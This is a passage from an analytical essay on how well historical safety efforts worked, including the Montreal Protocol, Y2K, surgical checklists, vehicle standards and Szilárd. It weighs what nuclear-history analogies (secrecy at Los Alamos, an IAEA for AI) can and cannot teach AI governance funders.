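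If the letter had any effect, it sped up the building of a bomb. Whether that reduced risk depends on how likely a German bomb was otherwise. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats the bomb's history as a source of hints rather than firm guidance, and the evidence about Szilárd supports little more than that.

### Twenty more leads

AI Impacts later made a wider search. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa gathered leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. He investigated 20 of them for about 30 minutes each. On each of seven criteria he gave a mark from 0 to 10, with high marks for resembling AI safety work. A high mark for feedback therefore means that the people involved had little of it. He then took a weighted average:

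| Criterion | Weight | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance of the threat | 20 | 45% |
| Little feedback while developing a solution | 10 | 23% |
| Complexity of the prediction required | 5 | 11% |
| Novelty of the threat | 3 | 7% |
| Severity of the threat | 2 | 5% |
| Little concern among scientists | 2 | 5% |
| Solution specific to the threat | 2 | 5% |

Korzekwa found too little information about one case, a 2006 conference on codes that quantum computers cannot break. The other nineteen averaged about 5.5. For comparison, he gave Szilárd 7.24, higher than any of the new cases, and Asilomar 5.70. Efforts against antibiotic resistance scored highest among the new cases at 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, a project developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers, at 6.80. The American reaction to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s scored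 lowest, at 3.22. Korzekwa considered six cases promising enough to investigate further, but he found no clear example of people acting decades ahead without wider scientific concern, similar experience or feedback.

These scores measure how closely each case resembles AI safety work, not whether it succeeded. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's book about overpopulation, scored 5.99, higher than Asilomar, although its predictions proved wrong. The survey therefore gives funders no base rate for success.

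The scores also depend heavily on dates. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it could make microbes resistant. According to AI Impacts, this was more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance. Korzekwa's formula gives 9.6 for 20 years' warning and 2.75 for none. If resistant bacteria were already known in 1945, the total for antibiotic resistance would fall by (9.6 − 2.75) × 20/44, or about 3.1 points, to about 4.0. That is close to the score for the Moscow–Washington hotline, which Korzekwa dismissed as a response to an existing problem.

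He acknowledged that the exercise was rough. He made a low and a high estimate for every case, and the high one was on average 80% above the low one. More than half of the cases could have outscored Szilárd on their high estimates, and all but four could have fallen below Asilomar on their low ones, so the exact order means very little.

MIRI and AI Impacts also reached opposite verdicts on geomagnetic storms. MIRI thought the storms too small to compare with AI, whereas Korzekwa of AI Impacts scored preparations for them at 6.74 and listed them among his promising cases. Severity makes up only 5% of his score. The verdicts depended heavily on the choice of weights, as decisions do when economists use similarity weights to choose between actions, and neither group could test its choice.

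### Why nearly every past effort had feedback

The cases differed from AI safety work most in how much feedback people had. The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback could learn from similar events. Those who prepared New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina knew what earlier hurricanes had done. The Swiss, who built mountain fortifications called the National Redoubt, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked.

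AI Impacts offers two readings of this. One is that feedback is abundant, so people working on AI should expect some too, even if they can't yet see where it will come from. The other is that AI is unusual because the first serious failure may be the last. On this reading, successes in other fields are a poor guide, since people in those fields could correct their mistakes.

AI safety researchers get some feedback by testing today's models and studying past incidents. As with incident reporting, this helps prevent a catastrophe only if the small failures are connected to the large one. Grace gives the example of people who fear that climate change will stop the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If they know that the chance of this depends closely on atmospheric carbon dioxide, they can measure carbon dioxide to learn whether their efforts are working, even if the current never slows.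 Nobody has established such a connection for AI, so the first reading is less reassuring than it seems.

The result may have a simpler explanation. People rarely keep working for years without any sign of progress, and those who do may leave too few traces for a thirty-minute search to find.

### Building a field early

Some funders support safety work mainly to build a community of researchers who will be ready when the danger is closer, rather than for its immediate results. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, examined earlier attempts to grow a field on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He chose fields that looked similar to AI safety research in mid-2016 and had useful historical sources. He found many candidates in existing collections of philanthropic case studies, including one that Open Philanthropy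 had discussed under the title "Philanthropy's Success Stories".

He concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these "often work". Bioethics, the one field he studied fairly thoroughly, is a good example. In the 1960s, heart transplants and medical scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly neglected. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and foundations paid for institutes where they could work on the questions full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

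Muehlhauser thinks the field would probably have grown much more slowly without $10–20 million of early funding, though he admits this is hard to know. He also says that the funders "got lucky" in how large their effect was, and that people still debate whether that effect was good for medicine. Growth is only a proxy outcome for safety work, since a field can grow without reducing the harm it studies.

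His shorter studies suggest some conditions for success. Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, grew from a meeting of 26 people in 1938 into the leading economic outlook in the United States and Britain by 1980. But its ideas favoured businesses and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Safety work that costs companies money can't count on the same support. American conservatives who wanted to change the law failed several times before a 1980 report by Michael Horowitz persuaded their donors to fund different organisations. The conservatives succeeded partly because they had time to notice what was failing.

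Muehlhauser also describes two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. By a cryonicist's account, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their society's rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott a company that sold them equipment.

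This is a plausible warning to a young field that needs help from established scientists. But it is weak evidence, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser mentions this possibility and is very uncertain whether the quarrels mattered.

### Which cases people remember

To turn "often work" into a success rate, Muehlhauser would have needed to count all the fields that funders tried to build, including those that left no journals or institutes behind. People who commission histories usually start from something that happened. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy*, for example, lists studies of how the Affordable Care Act passed, how campaigners won marriage equality and how the prices of HIV drugs fell. Grace makes a similar point about Asilomar. She found that the main actions largely achieved their immediate goals, but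 adds that this is unsurprising because they were "chosen after the fact for being important".

The size of this distortion is easy to underestimate. Suppose that people make 100 attempts to prevent various harms and 25 succeed. Historians write up 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. They will record 15 successes and 15 failures, and a reader will conclude that half of all attempts succeed. If they instead write up 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures, a reader will find 5 successes among 50 cases:

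| | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Historians prefer successes | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Historians prefer failures | 5 | 45 | 10% |

The odds of success among recorded cases are the true odds multiplied by the recording rate for successes divided by the recording rate for failures. Suppose the true success rate is 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. If historians are three times as likely to record a success as a failure, the recorded odds become 1 to 1. If they are three times as likely to record a failure, the recorded odds become 1 to 9. We could correct for this if we knew the ratio of the recording rates, but nobody knows it. If we know only that it lies between three to one in favour of successes and three to one in favour of failures, a record with 50% successes could come from a true rate anywhere between 25% and 75%. Collecting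 more cases in the same way would not narrow this range.

Historical cases can make success look either easier or harder than it is. Muehlhauser's cases probably make field-building look easier, because when funders succeed in building a field, the resulting departments and textbooks are easy to see. Cases like the 2008 crisis may make prevention look harder, because people often don't notice when a disaster has been prevented, while failures such as Katrina and Fukushima are well known.

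A single famous success is even less informative. Suppose only 5% of attempts succeed and historians record 60% of the successes. Among 100 independent attempts, there is still a 95% chance of at least one recorded success to cite.

Individual stories are also told selectively. Wellerstein says that many accounts of Szilárd play down his mistakes, because a lone visionary makes a better story than a committee. A reader who knows only these accounts will overestimate how easy it was in 1934 to see which of his ideas deserved support.

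The searches also overlap, and finding the same case again does not add to the number of precedents. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists six cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development, and these again include Asilomar and the actions of Szilárd and his fellow physicists.

A better search would choose its cases before anyone looked at the results, which none of these searches did. A researcher could take every disaster-prevention grant that one foundation made in, say, 1975 and find out what became of each. This would include failures and forgotten projects, but deciding which projects had reduced harm would still require an estimate of what would have happened without them.

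## Measured effects of safety work in older fields

Nobody can measure what Asilomar or Szilárd's warnings prevented. Some older fields have kept better records, which researchers have used to estimate what would have happened without a precaution.

The most reliable way to measure a precaution's effect is a randomised trial. If doctors give a drug to half of their patients, chosen at random, the other half show roughly what would have happened to the first half without it. This is impossible for a treaty that protects the whole atmosphere, and none of the studies of the four precautions below used random assignment. Instead, researchers simulated the world without the precaution, compared people who took it with people who did not, compared one period with the next, or projected a trend. Each method requires an assumption about what would have happened without the precaution. Nobody can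 check that assumption directly, and most of the disputes are about it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit production of CFCs and similar chemicals.

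To estimate what the Montreal Protocol achieved, atmospheric scientists simulate the "world avoided", in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) assumes growth of 3% a year. In its simulation, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The sunburning radiation in a northern summer more than doubles by 2060.

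Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, doubt that such growth could have continued until the middle of the century, because governments would probably have reacted to the mounting damage. They therefore asked what the treaty had achieved by 2013. They ran a model of atmospheric chemistry twice, both times with the actual weather of 1979 to 2013. The first run used the measured concentrations of the chemicals, and the second had production growing by 3% a year after 1987. The first run closely matched satellite measurements of ozone, which is a reason to trust the model's chemistry in the second.

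Without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. Ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. Sunburning radiation would have been 8–12% stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14% stronger in Britain. The model used real weather, so it left out the effect of ozone loss on the weather. Chipperfield and colleagues expect this made them slightly underestimate the loss over Antarctica.

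Later observations further support the chemistry. If the decline in these chemicals is healing the ozone layer, ozone should increase at particular heights and in particular months. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in satellite data from 2005 onwards. Solomon told MIT News that, "with 95 percent confidence", the hole is recovering.

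The 3% growth rate is much less certain than the chemistry, because it describes what governments and companies would have done. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) related CFC production to income per person in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988 and extended the relationship into the future. They estimated that production would have tripled in fifty years without the treaty, whereas growth of 3% a year would have multiplied it by 4.4. The difference is smaller over a shorter period. By 2013, production would have been about 2.2 times its 1987 level at 3% a year, and about 1.8 times at the steady rate that triples it in fifty years.

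But nine of the thirteen years Swanson and Mason studied came before anyone discovered the ozone hole, so their estimate is weak evidence of what countries would have done once they knew about it. In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the treaty's first targets were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. If each country cuts CFCs only as far as its own interest requires, in theory the cuts should rise almost in a straight line with national income, and Murdoch and Sandler found that they did.

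Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that much of Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data were other people's estimates, not measurements, and that the estimating method seemed to produce the link with income. The straight-line relationship disappeared when he used the figures countries had reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their data were the right ones to use because policy-makers had relied on them at the time. Wagner's objection weakens the evidence that countries would have made the cuts anyway, but it doesn't show that they would not have. The dispute concerns only the early cuts, and governments later made the treaty much stricter.

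There is strong evidence that cutting CFCs protected the ozone layer, but weaker evidence about how much of the cut was due to the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's impact depends on both how much the cut helped and how much of it the treaty caused.

### Y2K repairs

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites estimates that preparing for the change cost A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Hardly anything failed on 1 January 2000.

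Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the danger of Y2K beforehand, compares the countries that spent heavily on preparing for it with those that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. Most of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, as did many small firms in the United States. None of them had serious trouble. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, although the repairs prevented some minor problems. He thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke, except for a few systems where failure would have been intolerable.

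This comparison assumes that the countries that spent little faced the same danger as those that spent more, which Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, denied. When a market research company claimed that the world had overspent by US$70 billion, he told Chris Barton of the *New Zealand Herald* that the company had relied on places such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. Quiggin answers that this can't explain Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since old programs were the source of the problem.

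Some failures may also have gone unreported. Senator Bob Bennett, who led a US Senate inquiry, said people abroad had been too embarrassed to mention theirs, according to the Deseret News. In American surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults. The public noticed almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as evidence that firms could fix such faults as they appeared.

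A more serious difficulty is that repairs in one country could protect another. If an American company corrected a program and sold the new version in Italy, Italian users benefited without paying for repairs. Comparing Italy with the United States would then be like judging a vaccine by the health of a few unvaccinated people in a vaccinated town. Quiggin considers a version of this argument and asks why Australia did not copy Italy. That is a good reason to think Australia overspent, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired the shared programs.

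Quiggin also argues that people could have known by 1999 that the danger was small. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur that year and the other 65% from 1 January 2000. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is a little too confident, because if failures occur independently, a year without any is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number of up to three. By Gartner's proportions, that would mean up to five or six in 2000, which is still far from the collapse that some people predicted.

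A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that federal agencies had not wasted the more than $8 billion they spent on Y2K repairs. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), the committee's evidence was that private companies had also spent heavily and that their directors would not have permitted waste. But by Quiggin's account, directors had good reason to overspend, because anyone who opposed the repairs risked blame and lawsuits if something failed, while supporters could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

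Australia's official evaluation of its Y2K work was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* still found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on whether the work had been worth its cost, and hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### The surgical checklist

In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-point checklist for surgical teams. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals by comparing patients before and after its introduction. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that the share of patients who died within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. If the checklist caused this, it saved about one patient in every 140. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it.

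In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when hospitals across the province had to use a surgical safety checklist. They compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each period covered over 100,000 operations, and the death rate was 0.71% before the checklist, with no significant difference after it. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The researchers found no improvement in length of stay or readmissions either.

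The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in 2009. With 100,000 operations in each period, there would have been about 710 deaths before the checklist, and about 380 after it if the death rate had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals. Chance would typically change the difference between the two periods by only about 33 deaths. But the study had roughly an even chance of missing a reduction of one tenth, from 710 deaths to about 640. The result therefore rules out a large benefit in Ontario, but a smaller benefit that would still be worthwhile remains possible.

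Both studies compare hospitals with their own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort the results. In the 2009 study, complications and deaths fell even though teams did not follow every item on the checklist. This has led to debate about whether the checklist itself helped or whether a change in attitudes that came with it did.

Supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario's hospitals used it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) summarises an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, who did not believe the hospitals' reports that they used the list in every operation. Three Canadian advocates wrote in Longwoods, a health-care publisher, that they were troubled by the study's methods and feared that publishing it would harm patients. One of them had spent years helping hospitals across Canada introduce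 the checklist, so he knew the subject but also had a stake in it.

Leape may well be right that teams ticked boxes without doing the checks, but to a funder that would not justify the policy, because a regulator that requires the form still can't easily make a surgeon listen to a nurse. The 2009 result suggests what the checklist can do in hospitals that volunteer to test it, but the Ontario result is better evidence of the effect of requiring it.

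Ontario also had less to gain, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after they adopted it, though the patients and operations may have differed. In the 2009 study, the checklist appeared to reduce the death rate by 47%, or 0.7 percentage points, and anyone applying that result elsewhere has to choose between the two figures. A 47% reduction would lower Ontario's rate from 0.71% to 0.38%, while a reduction of 0.7 percentage points would lower it to 0.01%. We can tell that the second prediction is unreasonable because we know Ontario's death rate, but nobody knows the corresponding rate for an AI catastrophe.

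### Vehicle safety regulation

From the late 1960s, US federal standards required carmakers to protect people better in a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that this "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). His explanation was that drivers took more risks because crashes had become less dangerous to them, and his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) finds evidence of this response.

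Suppose a safer car reduces its occupants' chance of dying in a crash by 20%. If its owner then crashes 25% more often, the occupants' overall risk is unchanged, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But the car doesn't protect pedestrians, so if the driver also hits them 25% more often, 25% more of them will die. If Peltzman's explanation is right, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should therefore rise as cars become safer, which researchers can test.

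Peltzman studied how road deaths changed over time along with economic and other conditions. His counterfactual is the death rate expected from those conditions without the standards. Leon Robertson noted in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that several other researchers had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths inside cars.

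Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, later compared individual vehicles built under different rules, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. The federal standards were associated with far fewer deaths of car occupants per mile. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which is the opposite of what Peltzman's explanation predicts. Robertson estimated that there were about 37,000 fewer deaths in total.

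Comparing regulated with unregulated cars gives better evidence than national trends, because a recession or a change in fuel prices affects old and new cars at the same time. But regulated cars were nearly always newer, and people who buy new cars may drive differently from people who keep old ones. Adjusting for a car's age removes only part of that difference.

The dispute continued for years. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) reviewed the main studies and noted that many researchers believed the standards had saved no lives. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) was still testing how drivers respond to regulation. Robertson's evidence makes it likely that the standards saved lives, but Peltzman's question applies to other precautions too. A company whose AI model passes a safety test might use the result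 to justify releasing it sooner or with fewer other safeguards. A funder who measured only how well the test works would miss this.

### How well results predict other results

Even a reliable result from one place may not hold in another. Development economics has some of the best evidence on this, because researchers have tested the same kinds of programme, such as giving cash to poor families, in many countries. *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, by the economist Eva Vivalt, describes a database of such studies that she collected through AidGrade, a non-profit she founded. She and her colleagues recorded every result in the same way to measure how well one study's result predicts another's.

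Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that programmes' effects varied a great deal. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she adjusted for study size. Similarly, the checklist had a large effect in a trial but no clear effect under a government mandate. Vivalt appreciably reduced the unexplained variation by accounting for each study's characteristics, so a careful reader can do better than averaging past results.

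According to a passage by Vivalt quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, after one study finds a statistically significant benefit, the next has a 32% chance of finding one too. It has a 61% chance of an insignificant result and a 7% chance of finding significant harm.

An insignificant result does not mean that the programme failed. Even if a programme worked equally well everywhere, studies could be so small that only 32% of them detected the benefit. But studies that small would find significant harm only about 0.03% of the time, far less often than 7%, so small samples alone can't explain these figures. Vivalt's 2019 presentation of *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* lists differences in context and in how people carried out the programmes as possible causes, along with selective analysis and publication.

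This is a warning for anyone who reasons from aviation to AI. Suppose that the effect of a reporting scheme is the sum of an overall average, a deviation for its field and a deviation for the particular scheme. Someone who uses one aviation scheme to predict another can be wrong because the schemes differ. Someone who uses it to predict an AI scheme can be wrong because the fields differ as well. If the deviations are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up:

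variance of the error within a field = 2 × scheme variance

variance of the error across fields = 2 × scheme variance + 2 × field variance.

If schemes typically deviate by 3 points and fields by 4, the prediction is typically off by about 4.2 points within a field and 7.1 across fields. Changing fields can't improve the prediction in this model, whatever the true numbers are.

It might do so in reality if schemes vary less in the new field than in the old one. The development results are also only an analogy, since programmes for poor families may vary more than safety work does. Some knowledge transfers almost perfectly. Chlorine destroys ozone the same way over Chile as over Norway, so nobody needs to study the chemistry again in each country. Effects that depend on how people and institutions respond are more likely to vary, and most proposals for reporting, testing and regulating AI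 depend on such responses.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Estimate of the world without the work | Measured effect | Evidence that the work caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Simulation with production growing 3% a year | Prevented more than a doubling of northern ozone loss by 2013 | Strong for the CFC cuts, moderate for the treaty |
| Y2K repairs | Countries and firms that spent little | No clear difference in serious failures | Weak, because repairs may have protected others |
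| Checklist, eight hospitals | The same hospitals earlier | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Weak to moderate |
| Checklist, Ontario | The same hospitals earlier | No significant change | Moderate evidence against a large effect |
| Vehicle standards, Peltzman | National trends | No change in the death rate | Weak |
| Vehicle standards, Robertson | Vehicles built under other rules | Some 37,000 fewer deaths | Moderate |

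The Montreal Protocol and the vehicle standards are the most convincing successes. In both cases people could measure the harm regularly and understood the physical mechanism, and governments could enforce the rules on manufacturers instead of supervising everyone who used an aerosol or drove a car. There was plenty of feedback on the checklist, but researchers disagree about how it works, and it is hard to verify that teams use it properly. Programmers understood the Y2K fault well, but they had only one chance, on 1 January 2000, to learn whether the repairs had mattered.

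Four cases are too few to show that feedback, a known mechanism and enforceable rules make safety work succeed, or that AI safety work without them will probably fail. Each of these three features can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and four cases cover at most half of them. The two successes have all three features, so we can't tell which features mattered, or whether both succeeded for some other reason, such as the wealth of the countries that acted first.

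Coincidence is also likely. Suppose a feature has no influence on success and has a 50% chance of being present in each case. It then has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in both successes and in neither of the other two cases. Someone who considers ten such independent features has a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

A further problem is that researchers need feedback to measure success. A precaution that worked against a harm nobody could observe regularly would not appear in the table as a success. Feedback would therefore be common among measured successes even if it did nothing to make safety work effective.

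## Comparisons drawn between AI and other technologies

The Montreal Protocol and the vehicle standards dealt with harms that people could observe every year. Writers who fear a single AI catastrophe often compare AI with nuclear weapons instead, which could cause damage on that scale but whose safeguards have no comparable record of measured results. Others compare AI with electricity, the internet or genetic engineering. These comparisons lead to very different conclusions about how much safety work AI needs and how long people can delay it.

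### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", and followed up the reference lists. She included English-language articles and policy reports that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory.

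These rules suit a collection of lessons, but they make the sample a poor test of the analogy, because they exclude anyone who studied nuclear history, decided that it held no lesson for AI and recommended nothing. The 43 works also all draw on the same few decades, so they don't count as 43 separate precedents. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study is in the sample, acknowledge the problem of reasoning from a single case.

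Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some concern the years around the first bomb, when scientists and governments were only beginning to think about control. Others concern rivalry between states. For example, Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races with models of patent races. They find that investment in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, much as Peltzman thought safer cars encouraged worse driving. Another group proposes international institutions and treaties. The works on domestic regulation are mostly recent and draw on nuclear power stations rather than bombs. In one of them, Ortega recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. The funder's reporting standard would also need to specify this.

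### Concepts, warnings and options

The usual objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that the two technologies differ too much. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences matter more than the similarities, partly because tens of firms and countries are developing AI. Other critics add that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has uses throughout the economy.

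Hatz replies that the comparison is useful in several ways that don't require close similarity, one of which is that it provides concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues start from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if the other can always destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any state that tried to dominate the others with a superintelligent AI would risk attacks on its AI infrastructure, which might deter it from trying. People can examine this specific mechanism, for instance by asking whether states would notice such an attempt in time. But we can't learn from the Cold War how likely the threat is to work.

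In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international organisation control the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals won't see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

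Hatz is only partly right that differences between the fields can themselves produce warnings, on the grounds that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI. Predicting that a policy will fail for AI because it failed in another field requires the cause of failure to be present in both, just as predicting success requires a shared cause of success. The warning from the Baruch Plan is fairly good because we can name the cause, a weaker state's distrust of a stronger one, and can expect to find it again. A mere difference between the fields is less informative. If inspections worked for uranium because uranium is hard to hide, and AI software is easy to hide, we lose that reason to expect inspections of software to work, but they could still work for another reason.

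Finally, the history makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously proposed that governments hand over atomic technology to an international body, and Emery-Xu and colleagues revive that idea for AI. RAND (2025), an American research organisation, describes a workshop that used history in a similar way. Participants imagined a desirable future with AI and described how people might reach it. The organisers included history because such a future might otherwise be too hard to imagine. But a proposal isn't likely to succeed just because people once took it seriously. The physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan all failed. These were successive versions of one idea, so they don't establish a base rate of zero successes in three attempts.

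Hatz has a good answer to critics who call the comparison worthless, because the concepts, warnings and options it provides all help people decide what to investigate. This is the weaker kind of support that Bartha claims for analogies. But none of these aids yields a probability that a measure will work. To estimate that probability, the funder would need either a group of similar attempts with known results or a well-tested account of what causes success.

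### Espionage at Los Alamos

Some writers draw a more definite conclusion from nuclear history. One argument concerns a plan to postpone most AI safety work until just before someone builds very powerful AI. Researchers would then know what kind of system they had to make safe, and the leading project could do the work while it was still ahead of its rivals.

Ord (2022) rejects such plans in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. According to Hatz, Ord documents how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. He argues that an AI project with equally good security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, so rival teams would remain close behind, leaving very little time for research on safety and control.

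Secrecy did fail at Los Alamos, as the argument assumes. The most obvious difference between the two fields strengthens the argument, because secrets will be harder to keep at a company whose employees go home at night and change jobs than they were at an isolated wartime laboratory under military control.

The weaker premise is that leaked ideas are enough to keep rivals close behind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test of July 1945. It had stolen important ideas, but it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, in a country that the war had devastated. The length of the lead matters because

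safety work needed in advance = time the work takes − length of the lead.

If the work takes three years, people can do all of it during a four-year lead, but with a six-month lead they must do two and a half years of it in advance. The history of the bomb therefore supports postponing the work more than Ord's conclusion suggests, unless AI lacks the material obstacles that delayed the Soviet Union.

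More direct evidence for a short lead comes from the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI systems within months. The main techniques are well known, so rivals have little need to spy. This makes Ord's conclusion plausible for current AI, though it no longer depends much on the Los Alamos example. If computing power became as hard to obtain as uranium was, the lead could grow again.

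Even a short lead shows only that late safety work would be rushed, not that early work would succeed.

Others have drawn different lessons about secrecy from the same period. Grace found that Szilárd's efforts at secrecy had ambiguous success at best. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm by preventing organisations from deliberating properly and undermining the trust that cooperation requires.

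### An IAEA for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have suggested a similar body for AI.

The argument from the IAEA analogy assumes that the agency made the world safer, which is hard to establish. Hatz notes that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules. Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as one part of an effort that also required the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even if this combined effort kept some states from building nuclear weapons, we can't tell how much the inspectors contributed.

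The next premise is that AI shares the features that made inspections possible. Critics and supporters have mostly argued about four of them:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material inputs | Bombs need scarce nuclear material | Training needs advanced chips, but anyone can copy a finished model | Partly |
| Verification | Inspectors can detect and measure the material | Software changes quickly and is easy to hide | Not for software, perhaps for chips |
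| Developers | States controlled the early work | Private companies do most of the work | No, but this may matter less |
| View of the danger | Widespread alarm after Hiroshima | No general agreement | No, but alarm may not have been decisive |

Sastry and colleagues point out that advanced chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could control them somewhat as they control uranium. They concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Once someone releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, others can use the model without repeating the training. Nuclear weapons have no close parallel, since a country that steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and say that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They may be right about models already in circulation, but Sastry and colleagues'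 point may still hold for models that have yet to be trained.

Verification is the most common worry. Mauricio Baker, who studied where nuclear inspections succeeded and failed, thinks the difficulties for AI could be reduced to a level that inspectors have handled before, if they focus on hardware and if people develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. A funder could pay for that preparation, but Baker does not predict that it will succeed.

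How much private developers matter depends on what they can do that states can't. Governments already impose safety rules on private owners of nuclear power stations, so private ownership alone doesn't rule out an agency whose members are states. It would be a more serious problem if inspectors had to rely on the companies for all their expertise.

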